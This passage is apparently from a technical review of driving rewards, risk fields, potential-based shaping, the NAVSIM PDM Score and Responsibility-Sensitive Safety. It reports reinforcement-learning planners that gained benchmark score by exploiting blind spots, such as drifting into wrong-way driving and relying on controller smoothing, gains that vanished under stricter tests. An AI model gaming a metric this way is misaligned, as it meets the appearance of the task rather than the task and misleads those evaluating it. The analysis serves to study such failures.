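K = (1/g) · Σⱼ Iⱼ · maxₖ ρⱼₖ

where j counts the points on the path and k counts up to six surrounding vehicles. The field value ρ of one vehicle at one point is

ρ = w₁ · exp(−½[(Δx/X)² + (Δy/Y)²]) + w₂ · A

Δx and Δy are the distances from the point to the vehicle, along and across the road. The exponential is a Gaussian that equals 1 at the vehicle and falls smoothly towards zero with distance. Its widths X and Y are the minimum safe distances in the two directions, so a point one safe distance behind a vehicle scores 0.61 and a point two safe distances behind scores 0.14. The weights add to 1, with w₁ at least 0.5. Jin and colleagues don't give values for the widths, the weights or the gate's threshold.

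A is another Gaussian, in which each distance is multiplied by 1 or 0, depending on relative acceleration. As printed, multiplying by 0 makes the distance zero and gives A its full value, even for a vehicle 150 metres away. This is probably a notation error, but like the absolute speed difference in Yu and colleagues' junction reward, it is in the published formula. The examples below set w₁ to 1, which removes A.

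The factor Iⱼ makes nearby points count for more:

Iⱼ = 1 − exp(−c(g − j))

with c a positive constant. At the last point, j equals g and the factor is zero, so the target itself carries no weight.

The formula has no term for relative speed. With a safe distance of 45 metres, which Kumar and colleagues' rule gave for two cars at 30 m/s, a point 10 metres behind another vehicle scores 0.98. The field therefore gives a high score to the tailgater that TTC misses, but the score is the same if the vehicle ahead is a stationary lorry, which a car at 30 m/s would hit in a third of a second. Safe distances that varied with speed would partly fix this, but Jin and colleagues don't say whether theirs do.

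### What the maximum and the average hide

Taking the largest value among the vehicles instead of the sum solves the problem of the closed doorway. The point between the two vans scores 0.4, down from 0.8. But the maximum does not distinguish one nearby vehicle from several.

If the nearest vehicle is 1.5 safe distances ahead and the road is otherwise empty, the field at the car's position is 0.32. With three more vehicles at the same distance, one behind and one on each side, the maximum is still 0.32, while the sum would be 1.30. If the vehicle ahead stops suddenly, the car can brake or change lanes on the otherwise empty road, but when it is boxed in, braking risks a collision from behind and swerving risks one from the side.

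The maximum also creates a region where the score is flat. While the leader sets the score at 0.32, the agent can let another vehicle come from three safe distances away, where it would score 0.01, to 1.5 without raising the risk at that point. The agent therefore has a reason to squeeze into a group of vehicles if doing so saves time. This follows from the formula, but Jin and colleagues did not test for such behaviour.

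Averaging along the path hides short dangers. For example, a path might have ten points, 10 metres apart, and run straight through another vehicle at the ninth. With X = 10 metres and c = 0.3, this path scores K = 0.062. A path that stays more than two safe distances from every vehicle, with a field value of 0.1 at each point, scores 0.063. The gate would rate the collision course as slightly safer. The program recalculates K every tenth of a second, so the obstruction counts for more as the car approaches it, but by then the car has less room to respond.

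### The gate and its results

When K exceeds the threshold for a planned path, the program examines the planning policy's options in the three lanes. It picks the option with the highest expected reward among those whose K is below the threshold. If there are none, it picks the option with the lowest K. During training, a multiplier on K rises gradually so that the agent doesn't settle on an overcautious policy too early.

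The check on the control policy is less strict. If the risk is too high, the program calculates a cautious command from standard formulas for car-following and path-tracking. It then searches the range between the agent's command and the cautious one for the command with the highest expected reward. Since that range includes the agent's own command, the search can use a learned estimate of reward to select a risky command unchanged. As a safeguard, the program ends a plan early if it becomes risky after passing the check, and the planning policy chooses again.

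Jin and colleagues tested each version for 100 episodes of up to 100 seconds, in simulated traffic and in HighD, a dataset of recorded German motorway traffic. For comparison, they trained a simpler agent that outputs steering and acceleration directly.

| Agent | Collision rate, simulated traffic | Collision rate, recorded traffic | Average speed, simulated traffic | Lane changes per episode, simulated traffic |
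|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies, no safety mechanism | 0.07% | 0.05% | 12.7 m/s | 8.2 |
| Two policies with safety mechanism | 0.03% | 0.02% | 12.6 m/s | 8.0 |
| Direct control | 0.01% | 0.02% | 8.9 m/s | 1.1 |

The mechanism cut collisions by more than half with almost no loss of speed. Jin and colleagues don't define the collision rates, but they can't be shares of episodes, because one collision in 100 episodes would already be 1 per cent. If they are collisions per second of driving, 100 full-length episodes would contain about seven collisions without the mechanism and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the version without the mechanism kept the risk score in its reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gate alone.

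The direct-control agent had the fewest collisions in simulated traffic and tied for the fewest in recorded traffic. Jin and colleagues set it aside as overly conservative, which is fair for a car meant to make progress. But by driving slowly and staying in its lane, it avoided collisions at least as well as the faster agent did with the risk field.

### Potential-based shaping

"Potential" has another meaning in reinforcement learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, Klassen (2016) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for heading towards its goal and no penalty for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

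The arithmetic is simple. Let every step cost 1 and every step towards the goal earn a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back bring 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat them forever. The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell do this with a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For a step from state s to state s′, the added reward is

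F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode with states s₀ to s_T, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last states of an episode is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state fixes that number before the agent acts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

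Klassen gives the proof for single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

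This is the same equation with Q − Φ in place of Q, for a task with reward r + F. The best action in a state is the one with the largest Q, and subtracting the same Φ(s) from every action's Q does not change the order of the actions.

The theorem also has a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other addition of this type preserves the best policies in every environment.

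### A parked truck

Suppose a car must pass a parked truck to reach a goal worth 4 points. Passing takes ten steps, a risk field subtracts 0.5 points at each step, and γ is 1. A car that passes scores 4 − 5 = −1, while a car that waits behind the truck, outside the field, scores 0, so the best policy is never to pass, however safe passing may be.

The same field can also be used as a potential, with Φ = −0.5 beside the truck and 0 elsewhere. The passing car then loses 0.5 points when it enters the field, loses nothing during the nine moves within it, and gains 0.5 points when it leaves. These changes sum to zero, so the car keeps all 4 points.

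At each step, Jin and colleagues' reward subtracts 5 times the sum of two risk scores, one for the original plan and one for the updated plan. It also subtracts 10 for a collision. If both scores stay at 0.1 for one second, which is ten steps of the control policy, the reward subtracts 10 points in total, as much as for a collision. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) also puts a risk field in a driving reward. Using the change in potential between steps would give the same early warning without continually penalizing the policy for being near other vehicles.

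### Guidance or a changed goal

But without a lasting penalty, the potential provides no lasting protection. In the truck example, a car that passes with 10 centimetres to spare and one that leaves a metre both receive a total of zero from the potential. If the rest of the reward doesn't distinguish them either, the agent has no incentive to leave the wider gap. A designer who adds a risk score to a reward must therefore either let it change the best policy, in which case the score's errors carry over to the agent, or restrict it to affecting how the agent learns.

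Even that effect is unreliable. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava that ended the episode if they stepped in it. A potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance brought no detectable gain and more than doubled deaths early in training.

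They had predicted that requiring Φ to be zero at the end of an episode would cause extra deaths. Their potentials were negative everywhere else, so stepping into the lava raised the potential to zero and earned an immediate bonus. Halfway along the route, the straight-line version gave about 0.5 for dying and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. These rewards cancel over a whole episode, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate ones. A driving risk field used as a negative potential would have the same flaw. A car that crashes from a state with risk 0.9, ending the episode, would receive +0.9 for that step.

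Sometimes a designer wants to change which policy is best. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. With only a collision penalty, the reward was the same at any distance outside the pillars, and the arm learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of them. Hao then penalized the arm for every step spent within 8 centimetres of a pillar, and the smallest clearance rose to 47.9 millimetres. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger instead produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

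Hao then tested the arms on thicker pillars, with radii of up to 55 millimetres, compared with 30 in training. At the largest size, the arm trained without the field reached its goal safely in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. The arm trained with the field stayed above 88 per cent at every size, although its paths were about 19 per cent longer. It had learned to keep a fixed distance from where the surface had been in training, so its margin did not adapt to the thicker pillars, and its success rate began to fall at the largest sizes.

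## The PDM Score: planners trained on their own benchmark

The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) is part of a public benchmark, whereas each reward or risk field described so far belonged to one team's agent. Many teams now train their planners on the same score that the benchmark later uses to rank them.

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark of the same name. Its test set contains about 12,000 moments from recorded city driving. At each one, the planner receives camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It returns one plan for the next four seconds, and a program simulates a car following that plan. This is an open-loop test, because the planner never observes the result and can't correct its plan.

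Most recorded driving is easy. A simulated car that held its speed and heading constant scored 79 out of 100 on the full recordings. NAVSIM therefore removes the moments in which this car scored above 80, and it scores about 21 on the remaining test set.

### How the program calculates the score

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the five parts:

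| Part | What the program checks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Contact for which the car is to blame | 1; 0.5 after hitting a static object such as a traffic cone; otherwise 0 |
| DAC, drivable-area compliance | Whether every corner of the car stays on lanes, junctions or parking areas | 1 or 0 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
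| TTC, time-to-collision | Whether TTC stays above 0.9 seconds | 1 or 0 |
| C, comfort | Whether acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits taken from human driving | 1 or 0 |

NC and DAC act as gates on the score. A zero in either makes the whole score zero. Unlike the gates in earlier cases, they only change the score and don't block any of the car's actions.

The TTC limit is far below the 2 to 7 seconds used in the driving rewards discussed earlier, and the tailgating car from that discussion passes the check.

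Human drivers score 94.8 on the test set. They get full or almost full marks for everything except progress, where they average 87.5 because the rule-based planner would have driven farther. A planner can therefore beat the human score only by making more progress than the humans did. The larger version of the planner in *FPD-Drive* (2026) scores 95.5, which requires average progress of at least 89 under the formula. This higher score doesn't mean that the planner drives more safely than a person.

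### Traffic that repeats a recording

During the four seconds, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the planner cuts in front of another car, that car carries on as though the lane were empty. Blaming the planner for every collision would be unfair, so the program counts only three kinds: its car hitting something stationary, hitting anything with its front, or hitting something with its side while at a junction or in more than one lane.

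The score doesn't penalize the car for being hit from behind, and the TTC check also ignores vehicles behind it. A plan that brakes hard for no reason in fast traffic can therefore keep full marks for safety, although it loses some for progress and perhaps for comfort. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the scene behind the car has little effect on the score. It suggests that this may be one reason why a planner with only a wide front view scored 83.8, while one with cameras on all sides scored 84.0.

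### From ranking plans to training planners

The PDM Score comes from PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won a 2023 competition on the driving dataset nuPlan. PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three lateral positions to make 15 candidate plans, simulates each one, and follows the plan with the highest score. *DriveFuture* (2026) explains that NAVSIM later adopted this scoring function as its benchmark metric.

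Competitors soon trained networks to predict the PDM Score. The first NAVSIM challenge, in 2024, drew 143 teams. The winning entry, Hydra-MDP, estimated the parts of the score for a set of sample trajectories, then chose among them using those estimates and a measure of similarity to human driving. It later scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser, the model it extended.

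A formula can label as many trajectories as a developer wants, whereas a human driver supplies only one per scene. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulator on 8,192 typical trajectories in every training scene. The model learned which trajectories go with which scores, so that it could generate plans for a requested score. At first, requesting a higher score made the results worse, because the plans became aggressive and gave up safety for progress. The best-scoring trajectories often come close to a collision or to leaving the road, so a small error in generating one can cause either. The team reduced the problem by training on time to collision (TTC) and road position at every time step instead of a single pass or fail, and by adding noise to the labels for progress and for the total score.

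*FPD-Drive* adds training for its learned scorer on pairs of trajectories that have nearly the same shape but differ sharply in safety, because a scorer may score the unsafe one higher. A learned scorer like this makes its own mistakes in addition to the formula's blind spots.

Other teams use the score as a reward for reinforcement learning, or search for a high-scoring plan while the planner is running. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, a different team from the one that wrote the 2019 car-following reward, tested planners of both types:

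| Planner | How it uses the score |
|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (2B and 8B) | PDMS is the training reward |
| NoRD | PDMS is the training reward, but the planner can only choose from a fixed set of human-derived trajectories |
| Qwen-Drive | The reward changes the weights and adds a term for staying close to the recorded human trajectory |
| DiffusionDrive | Version 1 imitates human drivers, and version 2 adds reinforcement learning |
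| Plan-R1 | The reward adapts nuPlan's closed-loop score, from which PDMS descends |
| TOAD | A search looks for the plan with the best predicted PDMS, with penalties for discomfort and for straying too far |

They used the versions that the developers had released and compared each planner before and after optimisation.

### What extra progress can pay for

The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 competition. *NAVSIM* calls them robust because the top three entries in its challenge keep their places even when all the weights are equal. This result doesn't show what a planner would learn from the weights.

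When both gates equal 1, an increase of 0.1 in progress adds 5 × 0.1 / 12 = 0.042 to the score, and failing the TTC check subtracts 5/12 = 0.417. Over many scenes, 0.1 more progress offsets a rise of up to ten percentage points in the TTC failure rate. For example, a planner that is always comfortable scores 0.896 whether it has progress of 0.80 and passes the TTC check in 95 per cent of scenes, or has progress of 0.90 and passes in 85 per cent.

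If the outcome of each plan is certain, extra progress alone can't make up for failing the time-to-collision (TTC) check, because failing it lowers the score as much as cutting progress from 1 to 0. But a planner doesn't know exactly what other cars will do, and training favours the plan with the best average score. A bolder plan that gains 0.1 in progress therefore scores better on average if it raises the chance of failing the TTC check by less than ten percentage points.

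The same kind of calculation works for collisions, and resembles the risk-tolerance check that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier driving rewards. With full marks on everything else, a plan with progress of 0.8 scores 0.917 and one with 0.9 scores 0.958. The second plan has the better average as long as less than 4.3 per cent of its scenes end in a collision that scores zero. The break-even point is one collision in about 23 scenes, or roughly one every minute and a half of driving.

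These numbers depend on the weights a team chooses for training. Qwen-Drive's reward gives progress a weight of 6 and TTC a weight of 4, so a 0.1 gain in progress offsets a 15-percentage-point increase in TTC failures. Plan-R1's reward gives TTC five times the weight of progress, so the same gain offsets an increase of only 2 percentage points.

The analysis so far uses only the formula's arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues followed the score through its stages to find out what optimised planners do. A controller turns the plan into motion, then the program measures the motion, converts the measurements into marks and combines the marks.

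A difference between two plans can fail to affect the score because the score omits what differs, because both plans fall in a region where the score is flat, or because the controller turns both into nearly the same motion. Zhu and colleagues tested for all three blind spots.

### Driving on the wrong side

PDMS has no term for driving direction. Dauner and colleagues had implemented one, but left it out of the first challenge because the extra terms they tried either had technical problems or made little difference. They rewrote it for the later leaderboard, where the program records direction but gives it no weight in the score. They also left out traffic lights, because label errors often made the human driver appear to have run a red light.

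To test the effect of this omission, Zhu and colleagues took trajectories along the correct lane and shifted them sideways by up to 3.5 metres, keeping the same speeds. They looked for pairs in which both trajectories passed the two gates, had identical TTC and comfort marks, and made nearly equal progress, and found 42 in 37 scenes. On average, the wrong-way trajectory travelled 8.8 metres against the traffic, and the mean difference in PDMS was about 0.00002. If direction had been a third gate, the wrong-way trajectories would have lost 0.80 on average.

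The researchers built these trajectories themselves, so the comparison before and after reinforcement learning is better evidence of what planners do. Both ReCogDrive models gained PDMS while their average mark for direction fell:

| Planner | PDMS before | PDMS after | Direction before | Direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
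| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.981 | 0.968 |
| NoRD | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.946 | 0.963 |

This shift is small, but it is exploitation as defined at the start. Training on PDMS does not always cause it, since NoRD also trained on PDMS and improved on direction along with most other measures. NoRD began from a much weaker imitation model, which left more room for all its measures to improve together.

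TOAD's search shows the effect without any retraining. On a set of 450 difficult scenes, the plan with the highest predicted score gained 0.008 in actual PDMS after one round of search, while its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD limited this drop by using penalties and a final acceptance rule to choose its plan. After ten rounds, the chosen plan had a direction compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the candidate with the highest predicted score. Compliance rose slightly in another version that included direction in its search target, but that version also differed in its model and other weights, so the added term may not explain the whole increase.

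### Comfort that almost never fails

The planners failed the comfort check in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14 per cent. They can't fail one of its six tests, because the simulated car's reported sideways acceleration is always zero. Both versions of DiffusionDrive and the human drivers reached, on average, only about a third of the permitted limit at the most demanding moment in a scene, and everything below the limit earns the same mark.

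When several candidate plans tie for the highest PDM Score, a planner can't use the score to choose among them. DiffusionDrive's second version produces 800 candidates per scene, and in 274 of 450 scenes at least two tied for the top score. Those ties involved 147 plans on average, some nearly straight and others with repeated changes of direction.

Plan-R1 reports a change within the flat region. In nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, where the planner revises its plan ten times a second, reinforcement learning raised the planner's total score and its rate of staying on the road. Average peak jerk along the road also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ with recorded traffic and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ with traffic that reacted. The comfort mark showed no reliable change with recorded traffic and fell by only 0.009 with reactive traffic. The highest jerk figure is about a quarter of the 4.13 m/s³ limit,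 so passengers would hardly be in danger, but a threshold in a more serious part of the score, such as TTC, could hide a change in the same way.

Replacing the threshold with a gradual scale would not fully fix the problem, because the scale would still apply only to the motion that the controller produces, which can be much smoother than the plan. When Zhu and colleagues rescored existing plans with three such scales, the second version of DiffusionDrive kept between 65 and 98 per cent of its lead over the first.

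### Plans that the controller smooths out

NAVSIM's program scores the path of a simulated car rather than the plan itself. A controller called a linear quadratic regulator calculates the car's steering and acceleration to keep it close to the plan. If the plan contains small, rapid changes, the car may follow them only partly.

To measure how much this conceals, Zhu and colleagues edited plans before the controller received them. In plans from DiffusionDrive's second version, they replaced each intermediate position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70 to 74 per cent of the heading jitter, a measure of how unevenly a plan's direction changes, and moved the positions by about 0.4 metres on average. PDMS changed by −0.003 on one set of scenes and +0.007 on another, neither distinguishable from zero. In a second test, they evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's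 plans without changing the route. The largest change in speed fell by nearly half, and PDMS changed by −0.0002.

Reinforcement learning made such rough plans more common. The average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while in the simulated car's motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. This isn't necessarily a fault, since real cars also have controllers and passengers feel the car's motion rather than the plan. But a planner trained this way has received almost no penalty for roughness that the controller removes, so it may cause trouble with a controller that removes less of it.

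### When the controller changes

To test this, Zhu and colleagues moved to WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Each planner made a new plan every half-second for four seconds, in 288 scenes chosen because another planner had failed in them. In one version of the test, the usual controller followed the plans. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car at the exact position planned for half a second later. Each planner began both versions with the same first plan.

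| Planner | PDMS with controller, before → after optimisation | PDMS with playback, before → after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Reinforcement learning improved the results of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive with the controller but worsened them with playback. In playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 runs before this training and 111 after it. With the controller, the number fell from 66 to 27.

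When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole run, switching from the controller to exact playback lowered its score by only 0.005, so the trouble came from repeated planning. Most of its plans had the car slow down after the first half-second, but the next plan usually replaced this with a higher speed. Each new plan raised the speed predicted for the same moment by an average of about 2.2 m/s with playback, but only 0.6 m/s with the controller. In one scene the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s within four seconds and ran off the road.

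These figures show that part of ReCogDrive's and Qwen-Drive's improvement depended on a particular controller, which a single open-loop score can't reveal. They don't predict how often either planner would crash on a street, because real cars don't move by playback. NoRD and TOAD kept their gains in both versions, perhaps because of NoRD's fixed set of trajectories and TOAD's penalties, but Zhu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

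The study has other limits. It covers one released version of each planner, so its error ranges don't include the variation between training runs. The main comparison used only short, difficult scenes with recorded traffic, although the same three models also lost between 0.18 and 0.36 points in an earlier playback test with traffic that reacted. The study also doesn't establish which feature of the plans caused the reversal once the controller no longer removed it.

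Other closed-loop results also fall well short of the benchmark scores. DrivoR, the planner to which TOAD adds its search, matches human drivers with a PDMS of 94.8. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) reports that DrivoR completed an average of 49.8 per cent of its routes in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. A version of TransFuser with a PDMS of about 84 completed 38.9 per cent, so the planner that scored higher on NAVSIM also did better in HUGSIM. Harder scenes and imperfect images may explain some of the shortfall, but a planner can clearly match the human PDMS without driving as well as a human.

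### The extended score

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, revised the benchmark. Their Extended PDM Score (EPDMS) adds two gates, for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC), and changes the average:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Lane keeping (LK) is zero if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. History comfort (HC) joins the plan to the previous 1.5 seconds of human driving and then applies the old comfort limits, so a jolt at the handover counts. Extended comfort (EC) fails if two successive plans produce motion that differs too much.

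Cao and colleagues also added a filter so that the planner is not penalised for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the recording of the same scene. In their supplementary material, they describe a turn past a parked car where TTC briefly fell below the limit although the manoeuvre was ordinary and safe.

The larger change is a second stage. After planning from the recorded images, the planner receives artificial images from other positions the car might have reached four seconds later, about 12 per scene. It plans again from each, and positions close to the end of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Other vehicles now brake for the car, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths.

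Cao and colleagues compared the new score with results from nuPlan's closed-loop simulator for 83 planners. The two-stage score accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the simulator's results, and a single stage accounted for 70 per cent. They left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, which the simulator could not score. The learned planners they tested were of types that imitate human driving, so the agreement might not hold for planners trained on the score itself.

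Zhu and colleagues checked that case. On the same 450 difficult scenes, they compared the gains from reinforcement learning under three ways of scoring:

| Planner | Gain in PDMS | Gain in EPDMS for the same plans | Gain in EPDMS with both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.105 | +0.077 | −0.008 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.079 | +0.060 | −0.008 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.063 | +0.062 | +0.003 |
| NoRD | +0.152 | +0.145 | +0.079 |

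New terms alone removed a small or moderate part of the gain here. They removed more on the ordinary test set, cutting the gains of both ReCogDrive models by about half and DiffusionDrive's from 0.029 to 0.003. With the full two-stage test, the gains of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive became indistinguishable from zero, while NoRD kept about half of its gain.

Much of the loss probably comes from extended comfort. In the first stage, ReCogDrive-8B's average extended-comfort score fell from 0.77 to 0.20 after reinforcement learning, and Qwen-Drive's fell from 0.81 to 0.34. Extended comfort carries an eighth of the weight, so these drops could lower the planners' overall scores by up to 0.07 and 0.06 points, nearly as much as they lost between the second column and the first stage of the full test. The full test also used artificial images throughout, which may have contributed to the loss.

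### Blind spots that remain

Progress and TTC still have equal weights, so a gain of 0.1 in progress offsets a rise of ten percentage points in TTC failures. The TTC limit is unchanged, so the tailgating car still passes. Collisions from behind still don't count, although the original justification is weaker now that following cars can brake. Neither version of the score has a term for speeding, but progress beyond the rule-based planner's distance adds nothing to the score.

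The direction gate also exempts junctions and has a threshold. It gives full marks if the car never covers 2 metres or more against the traffic within one second. A car could therefore drive on the wrong side at 1.9 m/s indefinitely and still pass, though it would lose marks for progress and perhaps for lane-keeping. Even the older direction measure, which included junctions, gave a zero to only 31 of the 42 wrong-way trajectories.

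The human filter has created a new gap because it removes the planner's penalty on any part of the score that the human driver also failed, even if the two failed in different ways. If faulty labels make the human appear to have left the road, a planner that really drives onto the pavement in that scene loses no points. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures.

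The two-stage test exposed the most flaws, but developers often skip it. Cao and colleagues advise against reporting EPDMS on the ordinary test set, which has only one stage. In November 2026, *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* and *Latent-WAM++* both reported EPDMS on that set, and *Latent-WAM++* drops extended comfort from the formula wherever the program can't compute it. Autoware, an open-source driving system, also uses EPDMS in its analysis tools without the second stage.

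## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for the safe distance

If two cars drive at 30 m/s, one 10 metres behind the other, the time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite and the rear car passes the TTC check in the PDM Score. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) classes the situation as dangerous, because its test depends on how hard the two cars could brake, not on how fast the gap is closing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

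Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an alternative to demonstrating safety by mileage. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving, and the researchers assumed that society would expect a machine to be a thousand times safer. Showing that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would have to restart after every change to the planning software.

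### From driving rules to a distance

RSS is a mathematical version of the legal idea that road users owe one another reasonable care. It starts from five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is blocked, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, imagine that the leader, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower is travelling at v_r.

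1. During its response time ρ, the follower may still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. It then brakes at b, the least braking it can count on, and needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop.
3. The leader, braking at its maximum B, stops within v_f²/2B.

The safe distance is the follower's total minus the leader's:

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

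If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as the follower brakes less sharply than the leader (b < B), because once the follower is the faster car, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, since cars side by side in their own lanes are always close lengthwise. The cars must then make the "proper response" defined in RSS. A follower that is too close may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or more until the distance is safe again. The leader must not brake harder than *B*.

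### What the proof covers

For two cars in one lane, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the follower never hits the leader, provided that:

- the gap is safe when the follower sets off,
- the follower always makes the proper response,
- the leader never brakes harder than B and never reverses,
- b is smaller than B.

If the follower starts at a safe distance, the gap must shrink to d before a collision can happen. The follower begins its response at that moment, and by the definition of d it cannot reach the leader before it has either restored the safe distance or stopped. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks to d.

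The result also holds on roads with several parallel lanes, where no collision occurs if every car complies. A car can treat each neighbour separately because each response only limits the car's own acceleration, and the car can obey the strictest limit. Further definitions cover junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

A car that follows these rules can still crash. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it close in. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the rules to a contract under which each driver may rely on the others to comply. If someone breaks the contract, the rules help determine who is liable.

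But a situation can be dangerous even when the car would not be liable for a collision. In one example from the 2017 proposal, a pedestrian waits at a red light beside a crossing. The car has priority, so it may pass at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. A reward based only on RSS would give an agent no reason to slow down there. NAVSIM leaves a similar gap by counting only at-fault collisions. These gaps follow from the rules, and no experiment here shows an agent exploiting them.

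### Thirty metres or eighty-six

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the leader can brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance then depends on the other parameters:

| Response time ρ | Acceleration a during it | Follower's assured braking b | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0 | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 s | 0 | 4 m/s² | 86 m |
| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 103 m |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 70 m |

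In the first row, the stopping distances cancel, leaving the 30 metres the follower covers before it brakes. In the second, the follower needs 112.5 metres to stop after its response time, twice the leader's stopping distance. The last row uses example values Hasuo quotes from a calibration study.

The algebra is correct in every row, so the car's safety depends on which row engineers choose. If they set b to 8 but worn tyres allow the follower only 4, a follower that starts from the formula's 30 metres hits the leader about 3.1 seconds after the leader begins to brake. At that moment, the follower is travelling 16.5 m/s faster than the leader.

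Cautious values reduce a road's capacity, since a gap of 86 metres takes almost three seconds to cover at this speed. If B had no limit, the follower would have to treat every moving car as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, because they amount to what drivers may assume about one another.

### Road surface, slope and sensors

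*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) confirmed the formula for ordinary situations but found that it misses some crashes that happen during braking. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the project.

The formula can give too short a distance when the follower has better brakes than the leader. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the leader brakes at 4 m/s², and the follower responds one second later by braking at 8 m/s². The follower needs 26 metres less than the leader to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by 2 metres during the response time and by another 2 before the speeds match, so a follower less than 4 metres behind hits the leader. The 2017 proof excludes this case by assuming that the follower's braking rate, b, is below the leader's, B, although this assumption doesn't appear in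 the statement of the result. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula to cover the case.

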